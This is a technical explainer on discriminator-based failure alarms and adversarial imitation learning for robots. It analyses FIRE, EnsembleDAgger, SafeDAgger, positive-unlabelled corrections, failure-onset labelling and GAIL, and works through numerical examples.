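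A weaker statement does hold. With equal amounts of data from both sources, the ideal score averages at least 0.5 over expert pairs and at most 0.5 over policy pairs. The two averages add up to 1, because each pair contributes (p_E + p_N) × D = p_E to their sum, and p_E sums to 1. The expert average minus the policy average is the sum of (p_E − p_N)²/(2(p_E + p_N)), which can't be negative. On the road with the ditch, the averages are 0.63 and 0.37.

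So 0.5 is a reasonable dividing line for averages, which may partly explain why a rule that uses many steps can work. But the same result implies that the cut-off could become less reliable as the policy improves. If the policy's data came to match the expert's, both averages would approach 0.5, and small errors in the network would determine which side of the cut-off a score fell on. Two features of FIRE probably reduce this problem. The policy dataset keeps old rollouts, including early failures, so a better policy can score above the average of its predecessors. Corrections also add expert pairs in the states the policy drifts into, which raises p_E(s) where the premise is most likely to fail. Ablett and colleagues call the cut-off "somewhat arbitrary".

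### Measuring disagreement between cloned policies

Ablett and colleagues compare FIRE with an alarm that needs no examples of non-expert behaviour. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) trains several copies of the policy on the same expert data, each from different random initial weights. The copies learn to propose similar actions where there is plenty of data but can differ elsewhere, so a wide spread in their proposed actions suggests that the state is unfamiliar.

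A simplified example has three copies. Above an upright block, they might output moves of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 cm, with a standard deviation of 0.08 cm. Beside a tipped block, they might output moves of −1, 1 and 3 cm, with a standard deviation of 1.6 cm. When an action has several components, Kelly and colleagues compute the variance of each component across the copies, square these variances, add them and take the square root. They call the result the policy's *doubt*.

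EnsembleDAgger uses doubt during training to decide whether the policy or the expert controls the robot. The policy may act only if its doubt is below one threshold and the distance between its average action and the expert's action is below another. The second check needs an expert action at every step where doubt is low, so an unattended robot could use only the first. The pair of thresholds is still used as a baseline, for example in *CubeDAgger* (2025), a method for learning from interventions.

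Menda and colleagues tested the two checks separately on an inverted pendulum, with ten networks. They set both checks to let the policy act in the same fraction of all states. The distance check let it act in scattered regions where the policy and the expert happened to agree, some of them far from any training data. The doubt check let it act around states in the training data, which is good evidence that doubt measures unfamiliarity.

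Menda and colleagues treat unfamiliarity as a sign of danger. They explicitly assume that experts keep away from states close to failure, so states unlike the demonstrations are more likely to be near failure. This is reasonable for a driver who stays clear of walls, but less so for a delicate task such as setting a glass down near the edge of a table. Every demonstration of that task passes close to failure, so uncertainty will be low in those risky states.

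They also assume the expert mostly prefers one action in each state. If half of the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, networks trained with squared error will tend to learn the average of the two actions, and all ten may output the same action, steering straight into the obstacle.

Menda and colleagues left the engineer to choose the doubt threshold. In HG-DAgger, Kelly and colleagues calculated it from the doubt recorded each time the human took over. They used the mean of the last quarter of these values, because by then the policy was closer to its final form. To check the threshold, they ran a trained driving policy in simulation from starting states with doubt above and below it, all with another car less than eight metres ahead. Per metre driven, the policy collided 12 times as often from high-doubt starts as from low-doubt starts, and left the road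 20 times as often. When it left the road, it stayed off for an average of 3.7 seconds after a high-doubt start and 1.6 seconds after a low-doubt start.

These results show that the threshold separates riskier from safer starting points, but not how it would perform as an alarm, a use that Kelly and colleagues left to future work. A threshold at the mean would probably be too high for an alarm because, unless the recorded values are very lopsided, about half of those interventions happened when doubt was below the mean.

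### How well the alarms predicted failure

Ablett and colleagues ran their experiments in a physics simulator with a UR10, a common industrial arm, and a two-fingered gripper. There were three tasks:

- **Pushing:** the arm pushes a block until it is close to a second block. It moves in two dimensions, and the first block starts anywhere in a 25 by 10 cm area.
- **Two-dimensional pick-and-place:** the gripper picks up a large cylinder and places it on a coaster, with the same variation in starting position.
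- **Six-dimensional pick-and-place:** the gripper moves and rotates freely, picks up a long block and puts it on a plate. The block starts within a 5 cm square but can point in any direction, so the gripper often has to turn a long way before it can grasp it.

The state consisted of the exact positions and orientations of the objects and the gripper, so the discriminator never received camera images or noisy sensor readings. Ablett and colleagues did not test it on a real robot.

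For each task, they saved the policy and the discriminator 20%, 50% and 70% of the way through the FIRE run. They then ran each saved policy for 200 rollouts, letting every rollout finish even if the alarm sounded. This tests the alarm more objectively than the training loop does, where nobody learns whether a robot that the human stopped would have failed. They varied β to trace an ROC curve. For comparison, they trained ten cloned policies on the expert data available at each stage and varied the doubt threshold over the same rollouts. A third alarm sounded whenever either of the other two did.

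FIRE's alarm did better than chance in most of the nine cases. The revised paper is more cautious than the earlier version, which claimed that the alarm could almost always predict failures with some accuracy. FIRE had the better curve in some cases and the ensemble in others. The combined alarm was usually the best or close to it, and it still did reasonably well where the ensemble was best. Performance did not improve consistently as the system collected more data.

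The two alarms miss different failures. If all ten clones close the gripper slightly too early, they agree and doubt stays low, but the discriminator can recognise the mistake from earlier rollouts. In a state that neither dataset contains, the discriminator's score is unreliable, but the clones will probably disagree.

Combining two alarms also combines their false alarms. Suppose each alarm catches 60% of failures and interrupts 10% of successes. If their errors are independent, the combination catches 84% of failures and interrupts 19% of successes, raising balanced accuracy from 75% to 82.5%. If they catch the same failures but interrupt different successes, the combination still catches 60% but interrupts up to 20%, and balanced accuracy falls to about 70%. The combined alarm's good results suggest that the two signals overlapped only partly.

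There are three reasons for caution about the curves. The first is the small number of failures. If a policy succeeds 80% of the time, 200 rollouts contain about 40 failures, and a true positive rate measured on 40 failures is uncertain by up to 15 percentage points either way. This uncertainty alone could hide an improvement from more data, or change which method comes out ahead from case to case.

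Differences in rollout length could also raise the alarm's score. If successful rollouts end as soon as the block is on the plate, failed rollouts last longer and any alarm has more chances to sound during them. Even a simple timer would then score above chance. Ablett and colleagues don't report how long the successful rollouts lasted or compare their alarm with a timer.

FIRE's discriminator was trained on rollouts of earlier versions of the same policy in the same task, so most of the test failures probably resembled those in its training data. Ablett and colleagues did not keep any failure mode out of training, so their results don't show how FIRE would respond to a new kind of failure.

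### How late the alarm comes

Ablett and colleagues also plotted the average score at each time step for successful and failed rollouts, using the policies and discriminators from 70% of the way through. From these plots, they estimate the values of β from which the alarm should be right more often than not. Each step lasts 0.1 seconds, so these values translate directly into a delay:

| Task | Length of a rollout | β | Delay | Latest time at which the low scores can start |
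|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 7 s | 30 | 3 s | 4 s |
| Two-dimensional pick-and-place | 7 s | 35 | 3.5 s | 3.5 s |
| Six-dimensional pick-and-place | 8 s | 50 | 5 s | 3 s |

The delay takes up 43% to 63% of the rollout. In the six-dimensional task, if the arm behaves like the expert for four seconds and then drops the block, the alarm cannot sound before the rollout ends. The rule can only catch failures that begin early and continue, such as a gripper that misses the block and keeps reaching for it until time runs out. Ablett and colleagues acknowledge that the alarm will lag if the robot starts to fail earlier than it usually does, and that β becomes less useful as it approaches the length of the task. Their ROC curves are computed without a deadline for the alarm, so they do not reflect the lag.

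A smaller β would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms. In use, β starts at 20, a delay of two seconds, and then changes according to the operator's answers. Ablett and colleagues expect β to approach the length of the task only once the policy succeeds almost every time.

The revised paper limits the method to *quasistatic* tasks, in which everything moves slowly enough for momentum to matter little, so the robot can safely wait for the human's answer. A moving car can't safely wait like this. At 5 metres per second, about the speed in the HG-DAgger tests, a car covers 15 metres during a three-second delay, and the stationary cars on that road were only about 30 metres apart. Slow movement makes it safe to stop, but stopping doesn't undo anything that happened during the delay before the alarm, such as the arm pushing a block off the table.

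### What the results for the policies measure

In every task, FIRE's policies reached a success rate above 80% within 50 minutes of execution, or roughly 30,000 steps at ten steps per second. They also clearly outperformed policies cloned from complete demonstrations. Both methods used the same number of expert pairs, so the comparison is fair, and it shows that corrections were more useful than additional demonstrations in these tasks. More demonstrations did not always improve the cloned policies, which Ablett and colleagues attribute to the uneven quality of human demonstrations.

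Ablett and colleagues also compared FIRE with Discriminator-Actor-Critic, an adversarial imitation method that rewards the policy for high discriminator scores. They report that FIRE needed at least ten times fewer steps. Both methods started with the same demonstrations, but only FIRE received new human corrections throughout, so the result partly reflects this extra help. Discriminator-Actor-Critic also did not start from a cloned policy, because earlier work had found that this could harm its learning. Ablett and colleagues stopped some of its runs before they converged, once it was clear that those runs would take far longer.

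Neither comparison isolates the alarm's effect. The corrections might have improved the policy just as much if a human had watched and intervened without an alarm, as in HG-DAgger, but Ablett and colleagues did not run that condition. They also did not report how many interruptions the operator handled or how much attention the alarm saved. FIRE is named for its aim of reducing the burden on the expert, and testing whether it does so would require the same operators to train policies with the alarm on and with it off.

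## Non-expert, failed, unfamiliar and dangerous: what the labels mean

When FIRE halts a robot, a human judges whether the robot is going to fail. But the discriminator that triggered the alarm learned to classify state-action pairs by whether they look more like the expert's data or the policy's. The two judgments often agree, which is why the alarm did better than chance. When they disagree, the kind of mistake the alarm makes depends largely on where the discriminator's negative examples came from.

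### Four cases

A state-action pair is *non-expert* if the expert would rarely or never produce it. A step is *failing* if the robot is on course to miss its goal and will not recover by itself. A state is *unfamiliar* if it is out of distribution for the policy. A state is *dangerous* if a small error there could do serious or permanent damage.

| Case | Non-expert | Failing | Unfamiliar | Dangerous | Discriminator's score |
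|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy success: the clone follows the expert's path in small jerks and places the block | yes | no | no | no | near 0 |
| New tablecloth: everything else is as usual | no | no | yes | no | undefined |
| Dropped block: it lands a centimetre from where the expert puts it down | yes | yes | barely | no | 0 in theory, possibly high in practice |
| Narrow ledge: a robot crosses it exactly as the expert does | no | no | no | yes | 0.5 or higher |

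The clumsy success scores near 0, like the successful route that the expert never took, so an alarm would interrupt it.

The tablecloth appears in neither dataset, so it has no ideal score, like the far side in the road example. A discriminator that receives only object positions, like FIRE's, would be unaffected by the cloth, which happens to be the right response. It would be worse if every demonstration took place on a bare table and every rollout on the cloth, because a discriminator with a camera could then separate the datasets by the cloth alone and score all the robot's behaviour near 0.

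If the non-expert data includes dropped blocks, an ideal discriminator would score them 0, but a real network gives nearby pairs similar scores. If it gives every pair in a small region around the plate the same score, and that region contains 90 expert pairs and 30 policy pairs, 10 of which are drops, then that score is 90/120 = 0.75, even for the drops.

Suppose the expert spends 10% of its time on the ledge and the clone spends 5%. The discriminator gives the ledge a score of 0.67 and doesn't flag it, because the loss doesn't account for how harmful a mistake there would be.

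Operators mostly care about failure and danger, and choosing the negative examples is the main way to make the score reflect them better.

### Where negative examples come from

The policy's own rollouts are the cheapest source. The only thing their label records is who was acting.

Keeping only the failed rollouts requires labeling each rollout with its outcome, and the discriminator then compares expert data with failures. A clumsy but successful rollout belongs to neither dataset, so its score is again undefined. *SAFE* (2025), a failure detector for robots that follow written instructions, avoids this by taking both successes and failures from the policy's own rollouts, so the robot's style of movement no longer reveals the class.

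Labels from human interventions depend on the operator's judgement. In HG-DAgger, the operator takes over one reaction time after judging a state unsafe. A nervous operator and a relaxed one would label the same rollouts differently.

Another option is to compare the policy's action with the expert's. Zhang and Cho (2016) did this in SafeDAgger, an extension of DAgger introduced in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They trained a second network, the *safety policy*, to predict from the camera image whether the driving policy's steering would deviate from the expert's. A frame counted as unsafe if the squared difference exceeded 0.0025, which is a difference of 0.05 on a steering scale from −1 to 1. They chose this threshold so that roughly 20% of the initial frames would be labeled unsafe. After training, the safety policy makes its predictions without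 the expert, who takes the wheel only when it predicts a deviation.

A policy trained by cloning alone drove perfectly on three racing-simulator tracks it had not trained on when SafeDAgger's safety policy could hand control to the expert. The expert was a program with access to the simulator's true state, and it drove 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic. SafeDAgger also added the flagged frames to its training data, and its policy improved faster than one that received the same number of frames picked at random from DAgger's rollouts.

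Deviation from the expert is evidently a useful warning, but it isn't the same as danger. Steering 0.06 away from the expert counts as unsafe even on a wide, empty road, while steering 0.04 away counts as safe even beside another car. The label also ignored the brake, so a policy that matched the expert's steering while driving into the back of a stationary car would have counted as safe throughout. The labels apply to only one version of the driving policy, so Zhang and Cho retrained the safety policy after every update.

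*Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (Sun, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) trains its discriminator without rollouts. It pairs each expert state with random actions and uses the results as negatives. Both classes contain the same states, so the state ratio is 1 and only the action can lower the score. A negative label therefore means "not what the expert did here". The negatives don't cover a tipped block, because no expert state contains one. Most random actions are also very wrong, whereas a clone's errors tend to be small. If each component of a movement can be anything from −5 to 5 cm, a random value has about a 10% chance of falling within half a centimetre of the expert's. With six such components, the chance that all six are that close is one in a million, so hardly any of the negatives are slightly wrong actions.

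The most direct way to collect failure data is to make the robot fail, but on real hardware this is slow and sometimes dangerous. A policy that fails 5% of the time needs about 4,000 rollouts to produce 200 failures. At eight seconds each, that takes nearly nine hours, not counting the time to reset the scene or replace broken parts. Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, point out that engineers need to observe the same failures they want to prevent. They instead built a digital twin, a simulated copy of the scene, from 100 photographs in about 20 minutes. In the twin they moved objects by up to 5 cm, rotated them by up to 30 degrees, injected noise, and deliberately pushed the policy towards the edge of the region where it succeeds. This produced about 500 rollouts per task, about 40% of which failed.

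These labels record failure, but only under the disturbances someone chose to apply. The twin's model of the arm is also kinematic, meaning it describes motion but not forces, so a grip that slips because of a worn finger pad would probably not show up.

### Good behaviour among the negatives

If the aim is to detect failure, using all rollouts as negatives mislabels the good behaviour in some of them. In the example of the road with the ditch, suppose half the policy's driving comes from runs just like the expert's, and half from failed runs that spend 80% of their time in the ditch and 20% at the edge. Together they give the same non-expert visits as before (40% centre, 20% edge and 40% ditch). Every visit to the centre comes from a good run, yet the centre scores only 0.67. If the policy improves until 90% of its driving is good, that score falls to 0.53, even though driving in the centre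 is no worse than before.

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, argue that rollouts should count as *unlabelled*, a mixture of good and bad. They apply a correction from positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a classifier from positive examples and an unlabelled mixture. Let η be the share of good behaviour in the rollouts, and assume that this good behaviour has the same distribution as the expert's. The derivation is short:

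1. The density of rollout pairs is p_U = η p_E + (1 − η) p_F, where p_F is the density of failed behaviour.
2. Rearranging gives (1 − η) p_F = p_U − η p_E.
3. The loss on failed behaviour, which nobody can measure directly, therefore equals the loss on all rollout pairs minus η times the loss that expert pairs would incur if they carried the non-expert label.

With cross-entropy, the corrected loss is

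L = η E_E[−log D] + E_U[−log(1 − D)] − η E_E[−log(1 − D)]

where E_E and E_U are averages over expert and rollout pairs. Minimising it separately for each pair, as before, gives D = η p_E / p_U. This is the probability that a rollout pair is good.

| Cell | Plain score, 50% good | Corrected score, 50% good | Plain score, 90% good | Corrected score, 90% good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.67 | 1 | 0.53 | 1 |
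| Edge | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Ditch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The corrected score stays at 1 in the centre as the policy improves, and it rises at the edge because fewer of the visits there come from failed runs.

The correction needs a value for η, which is usually a guess. If the true share is 0.5 and the engineer enters 0.3, all the scores shrink by the same factor and the edge falls to 0.30. If the engineer enters 0.6, the formula gives 1.2 for the centre, which is impossible, and the loss has no minimum. The same thing can happen with the correct η if a large network memorises individual expert pairs that have no close match among the rollouts. Pushing their scores towards 1 makes the subtracted term grow without limit. Xu and Denil therefore use a version that stops the last two terms from adding up to much less than zero. (Where their paper writes this out for adversarial imitation,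 it appears to swap the expert and rollout averages. The general formula is correct.)

A more basic limitation is that the correction identifies a success only if it resembles the expert's, although Xu and Denil want to separate success from failure. The clumsy success has p_E = 0, so it scores 0 with or without the correction. *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2022), which uses a discriminator to weight training data, describes a related case. If the expert dataset covers only the ends of a task, good beginnings in the unlabelled data look unlike any of the expert data.

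Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, tested the correction on a simulated arm. Each task had 8,000 recorded episodes, about a quarter of them successful, but at most 298 served as demonstrations, so the unlabelled data contained well over a thousand successes. They trained policies using the classifier's score as a reward. With the correction, the average return rose from 173 to 214 in a sliding task and from 232 to 257 in a stacking task. This suggests that the mislabelled successes harm the policies, though the experiment did not measure how well the scores would work as an alarm.

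### Finding the mistake in a failed rollout

Recording which rollouts failed does not show which steps were bad. If ten of twenty rollouts of the block task fail because the block slips at step 61, labelling by rollout marks all 800 steps of the failed rollouts as failing, even though 600 of them came before the slip. The first 60 steps look the same in the successful rollouts, where they have the opposite label, so the best possible score for them is 0.5.

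Half of these rollouts failed, so 0.5 is a correct estimate of the chance of success. It is a poor indicator of whether anything has gone wrong yet, and an alarm with a cut-off near 0.5 could sound at any point in a faultless approach. SAFE trains on labels of this kind and does not need a record of when a failure began. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) objects that the mislabelled early steps blur the boundary between normal and failing behaviour, and shows one rollout in which SAFE's alarm comes too early and another in which it comes too late.

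An alternative that takes little effort is to label by *time before failure*, marking only the last k steps before the visible event. Suppose the gripper takes a bad hold at step 40 and the block falls at step 60. With k = 10, the first ten steps after the bad hold count as normal, while with k = 30, about ten good steps before it count as failing. No single k suits both a slow slip and a sudden collision, and a rollout that runs out of time has no event to count back from. Labels can also mark whether something will happen later. In one additional run, Zhang and Cho trained their safety policy to predict deviations one second ahead and saw a similar trend to the main experiment.

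A person can instead watch the recording and mark where the failure starts, but this requires a definition of failure. Ma and colleagues mark a step as failing when the robot no longer makes meaningful progress, for example because it has missed the object or is stuck. *ProTracer* (2026), which diagnoses failures after the fact, uses the earliest deviation from which the robot never returns to a successful course. If an arm fumbles at step 20, recovers, and drops the block at step 60, the first definition could put the start of the failure at step 20, while the second puts it at step 60. The second matches "failing" as used here, but it can only be applied after seeing the rest of the episode.

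Labelling every frame by hand takes a lot of work, so Ma and colleagues first train their detector on rough labels computed from the robot's planned movements. These labels indicate failure when successive plans disagree or movements are unusually large. A person then labels only the rollouts about which the detector is most uncertain. Ma and colleagues intend the rough labels to catch both erratic and frozen robots, but the labels seem to miss the frozen ones. They are based on a weighted sum of the signals, which is high for an erratic robot but low for a frozen one, because a frozen robot's movements are small and its plans are consistent. The human labels then have to correct the mistake.

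*Multiple-instance learning* needs no step labels. It treats each rollout as a bag of steps and assumes that a failed bag contains at least one bad step, while a successful bag contains none. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, build a detector on this idea. It outputs a failure score, which runs in the opposite direction to D, so high means failing. Their first loss term compares only the highest score in a failed rollout with the highest in a successful one:

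max(0, m − highest failed score + highest successful score)

where m is the required margin. Suppose a failed rollout scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.6, a successful one scores 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and m is 0.6. The loss is 0.6 − 0.7 + 0.3 = 0.2. Training raises the 0.7 and lowers the 0.3, with no direct pressure on the other steps, so nothing forces the good early steps of the failed rollout to look bad.

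A second term takes the sharpest rise in the failed rollout's score, here from 0.2 to 0.7, as the start of the failure. It requires the average score from that point on (0.65) to exceed the average before it (0.15) by a margin.

The weakness is that the highest score may not fall on the mistake. A block lying on the floor is much easier to recognise than a slightly crooked grip, and either would satisfy the first term. The second term takes its starting point from the detector's own scores, so it could reinforce a late guess. Park and colleagues report that the estimated start was close to the one marked by human annotators, and that training with the annotated start gave comparable results. Their detector's balanced accuracy exceeded the best competing classifier's by up to 11.7 percentage points.

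### Inferring blind spots from imperfect feedback

*Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) studies a case in which even a perfect observer gives contradictory labels. The agent learns in a simulator that lacks some feature of the real world. For example, a self-driving car that can't distinguish an ambulance from a large white car drives on when it should pull over. The paper calls an observation a *blind spot* if the agent's action is unacceptable in at least one real situation that produces that observation.

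An ordinary discriminator with the same inputs would struggle here. If 1% of large white vehicles are ambulances, the expert drives on in 99% of encounters and the clone in all of them. If both datasets contain the same number of encounters, the discriminator gives driving on a score of 0.99/(0.99 + 1), which is just under 0.50 and too close to it to serve as a warning.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues collect labels from an *oracle*, an observer who sees the true situation. With *corrections*, the agent acts while the oracle judges each action and overrules the unacceptable ones. One "unacceptable" label proves that an observation is a blind spot, but an observation with only "acceptable" labels may still be one. With *demonstrations*, the oracle acts and the agent records where it would have acted differently. These labels are less reliable because two different actions can both be acceptable,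 so a harmless difference may be mistaken for a failure.

The Dawid-Skene algorithm combines the labels by alternating between two estimates. It starts with a guess about which observations are blind spots, and estimates how common blind spots are and how often blind spots and safe observations receive each label. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each observation is a blind spot. Suppose 20% of observations are blind spots, and "unacceptable" makes up 60% of the labels for blind spots and 5% of those for safe observations. An observation with two "unacceptable" labels out of five then has a 73% chance of being a blind spot, although a majority vote would label it safe. A classifier trained on these estimates extends them to unlabelled observations, and the agent asks for help when the classifier predicts a blind spot.

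The experiments used two simple video games with hidden features, and a simulated oracle instead of human participants. In the first game, the agent catches falling fruit but can't see that some of it is bad. Ramakrishnan and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged observations that are blind spots with the share of blind spots flagged, and has a maximum of 1. With a lenient oracle that objected only to serious mistakes, corrections scored 0.64 on labelled observations and 0.52 on new ones. Demonstrations scored 0.21 and 0.27. A good player avoids bad fruit, so the demonstrations contained few situations where the agent would go wrong.

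More accurate labels did not always make the agent safer. The second game was a version of Flappy Bird in which some pipes require the bird to fly low, again with a lenient oracle:

| Source of labels | Average reward | Share of steps on which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | −316 | 0% |
| Demonstrations, every difference counted as unacceptable | −186 | 23% |
| Demonstrations, differences reviewed by the oracle | −373 | 5% |
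| Corrections | −125 | 14% |
| Always asks | 13 | 100% |

Reviewing the differences removed false "unacceptable" labels, but the agent then performed worse than if it had never asked for help. The false labels had made it cautious near the start, where it needed to fly low. Without them, it flew high into a region the demonstrations did not cover.

The fruit game showed a similar effect when the oracle's demonstrations were acceptable but not optimal. The algorithm labelled 93% of observations correctly, up from 48%, yet the reward with help available fell from 45 to −10. The algorithm had underestimated how common blind spots were, so it set the threshold for asking for help too high. Its ranking of observations was excellent, and when it was given the true share of blind spots, the agent did much better than one trained on optimal demonstrations.

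Corrections have gaps too, because the oracle steers the agent away from the worst states before it reaches them. Those states never receive a label, so an agent that starts near one has no warning. Ramakrishnan and colleagues learned how observations follow one another and used this to extend each "unacceptable" label to the states that would probably have come next. This improved the reward in both games but risked marking some safe states as blind spots. An alarm like FIRE's also limits the training data, because whenever it halts the robot early enough to prevent a failure, the discriminator gets no example of that failure.

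## Generative adversarial imitation: the same classifier used to train the policy

Adversarial imitation learning uses a discriminator's score as a reward for training the policy to behave more like the expert. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced its best-known form, GAIL. The learner receives a fixed set of demonstrations, with no further access to the expert and no other feedback on its performance. It can practise without limit, so most of this work takes place in simulation, where it can drop thousands of blocks without causing damage.

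### How GAIL trains a policy

With 1 meaning expert, the objective is

min over π, max over D: E_E[log D(s,a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λH(π)

Here E_E and E_π are averages over the expert's pairs and the policy's pairs. H(π) is the policy's entropy, which measures how random its actions are, and λ is the weight on that entropy. Ho and Ermon use the opposite labels, with D near 1 for the learner, so their D is 1 − D here.

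The first two terms are the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed, so maximising over D is ordinary classifier training. Training the policy lowers the same quantity, which makes the two datasets harder to tell apart. GAIL alternates between the two:

1. Run the current policy and record its state-action pairs.
2. Update the discriminator by one gradient step, using these pairs as negatives and the demonstrations as positives.
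3. Give each recorded pair the reward −log(1 − D(s,a)), and update the policy by reinforcement learning so that it collects more reward over the rest of a rollout.
4. Go back to step 1 with the new policy.

Reward estimates from a few rollouts are noisy, so the policy update uses TRPO, which limits how far the policy can change at once.

On the road with the ditch, the car earns a reward of log 3 = 1.10 for each step in the centre, 0.69 for each step at the edge and nothing for each step in the ditch. If a steering error puts the car in the ditch, it therefore earns no reward until it gets out. Unlike behavioural cloning, GAIL takes the later effects of an error into account and trains on the states that the policy reaches, so the car can learn to leave the ditch without anyone labelling the right action.

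### The quantity that GAIL minimises

Suppose the discriminator reaches its ideal score, p_E/(p_E + p_N), before each policy update. Putting that score into the first two terms of the objective gives

KL(p_E ‖ m) + KL(p_N ‖ m) − 2 log 2, where m = (p_E + p_N)/2

KL(p ‖ m) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/m) over samples from p. The sum of the two divergences is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, although most textbooks halve it. The sum is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 log 2, about 1.39, when they do not overlap. GAIL therefore searches for the policy whose occupancy measure has the smallest Jensen-Shannon divergence from the expert's, adjusted by the entropy term. Ho and Ermon dropped the entropy term in eight of their nine tasks by setting its weight λ to zero.

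In the road example, the poor policy spends 40% of its time in the ditch, and the two divergences are 0.23 and 0.12, which add up to 0.35. If the policy moves 30% of its time from the ditch to the centre, leaving 10% in the ditch, the sum falls to 0.07.

In experiments with simulated robots, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the hardest task, a walking humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of data tested, while cloning never got above 60%. The comparison favours GAIL somewhat. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that this setup keeps only every twentieth step of each demonstration to make imitation harder, and that cloning is competitive when it gets the full demonstrations.

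GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment. Kostrikov and colleagues report that it can take as many as 25 million steps, or about 29 days of continuous movement for a real robot arm running at ten steps per second.

### Keeping old rollouts as negatives

Discriminator-Actor-Critic, the method Ablett and colleagues compared FIRE against, reduces the amount of practice by a factor of about ten on average. It stores all transitions in a *replay buffer* and reuses them to train both the policy and the discriminator. The negatives therefore come from a mixture of all the policies that existed during training, not only the latest one.

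In theory this changes the objective. Recovering GAIL's comparison with the current policy would require weighting each stored pair by p_π(s,a)/p_R(s,a), where p_π is the pair's density under the current policy and p_R is its density in the buffer. Kostrikov and colleagues leave this weight out because the densities are hard to estimate and the weighted updates could be erratic, and they report that the method works well without it. A discriminator trained repeatedly on the same stored data can easily overfit, so they add the gradient penalty that FIRE also uses.

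Their paper also shows that a discriminator can be a misleading reward even when its scores are ideal. The reward −log(1 − D) is never negative, so a longer rollout can collect more of it. In a block-task version of their example, the expert picks up the block and places it on the plate. A second policy picks up the block, puts it back, picks it up again and then places it on the plate. Picking up the block accounts for half of the pairs in both datasets, so it scores 0.5. Placing it on the plate accounts for half of the expert's pairs and a quarter of the second policy's, so it scores 0.67. Only the second policy puts the block back, so that scores 0. The expert's rollout gets a total reward of 0.69 + 1.10 = 1.79, while the second policy's gets 0.69 + 0 + 0.69 + 1.10 = 2.48.

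The alternative reward log D is never positive, which encourages a policy to end the rollout early, even by failing. Kostrikov and colleagues instead learn a reward for the state after a rollout ends, so that the discriminator can also compare how expert and policy rollouts finish. They note that a reward with a fixed sign can sometimes produce good policies even without expert demonstrations. Good policy performance is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator is good.

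### Reward and alarm compared

| | GAIL | Run-time alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the negatives | The policy in training, or all its past versions with a replay buffer | The engineer chooses: rollouts, failures only, or other data |
| Does D keep changing? | Yes, alongside every policy update | Usually fixed during a rollout; FIRE updates it between rollouts |
| Does training push the policy towards high scores? | Yes | No; FIRE's policy clones the expert data |
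| What counts as success | D cannot tell the policy from the expert | D separates failing from successful behaviour |

The two uses conflict in the bottom row. In GAIL, the discriminator's accuracy should fall towards chance as training succeeds, but a discriminator with chance accuracy is useless as an alarm.

The two uses may also favour different scores outside the expert's data. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Imitation from Observation*, plotted rewards in a toy problem with one-dimensional states. The reward from an ordinary discriminator dropped sharply just outside the expert's data, while their own method's reward fell gradually. They prefer the gradual slope because it can guide a learner back from far away. An alarm doesn't have to guide a learner, so a sharp drop at the right place would suit it better.

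### Why a finished GAIL discriminator should make a poor alarm

If GAIL fully succeeds, the policy's data match the expert's, so the ideal score is 0.5 wherever the expert goes and undefined everywhere else. In the driving example, the ditch scores 0 early in training because the policy often drives there. Once the policy has learned to stay out, the negatives no longer include the ditch, and nothing in the loss keeps its score low. The score may stay low from earlier training, but it may equally drift, so the alarm may not go off if a gust of wind later pushes the car into the ditch.

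In practice, training never gets that far. Suppose it stops when the car still spends 2% of its time in the ditch. The ideal score there is still 0, so in principle the discriminator is well suited to catching exactly the failures that the finished policy makes. But the loss barely penalizes it for missing them. Giving the ditch a score of 0.5 instead of 0 adds only 0.02 × 0.69 = 0.014 to a total loss of about 1.37, or 1%. Random differences between the expert's few demonstrations and the policy's rollouts could easily outweigh that.

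A replay buffer handles this problem better because it keeps old failures. If half of the buffer comes from the early policy and half from a later one that matches the expert, the stored visits are 60% centre, 20% edge and 20% ditch. The ideal scores are then 0.57, 0.50 and 0, so the ditch still scores 0 after the policy has stopped driving there. This requires leaving out the weight p_π/p_R, which would be zero for every pair in the ditch and bring back the original problem.

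A discriminator trained this way resembles FIRE's, which also uses old rollouts as negatives, but the stored failures may be less useful than FIRE's. FIRE starts with a cloned policy that can nearly do the task, so its failures are things like crooked grips and near misses. GAIL, in its original form, starts with a randomly initialised policy that mostly moves the arm aimlessly, so the buffer could contain a million failed steps but very few in which the gripper closes slightly too early.

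### How trained discriminators score new expert behaviour

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) observe in *DiffAIL* that, in practice, adversarial training ends before the discriminator's score converges to 0.5, and that the discriminator often overfits the demonstrations. To measure the overfitting, they trained on four expert trajectories in each of four simulated walking and running tasks, then scored 36 further expert trajectories. They counted an expert pair as recognised if it scored at least 0.5.

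GAIL's discriminators classified between 81.7% and 90.5% of the new expert pairs as expert, depending on the task. This version of GAIL used a replay buffer, so keeping old data did not prevent the problem. Each trajectory had 1,000 steps, so in the worst task the discriminator scored an average of 183 expert steps per trajectory below 0.5. FIRE's rule of waiting for several low scores in a row would help if these errors were scattered, but Wang and colleagues do not report whether they were.

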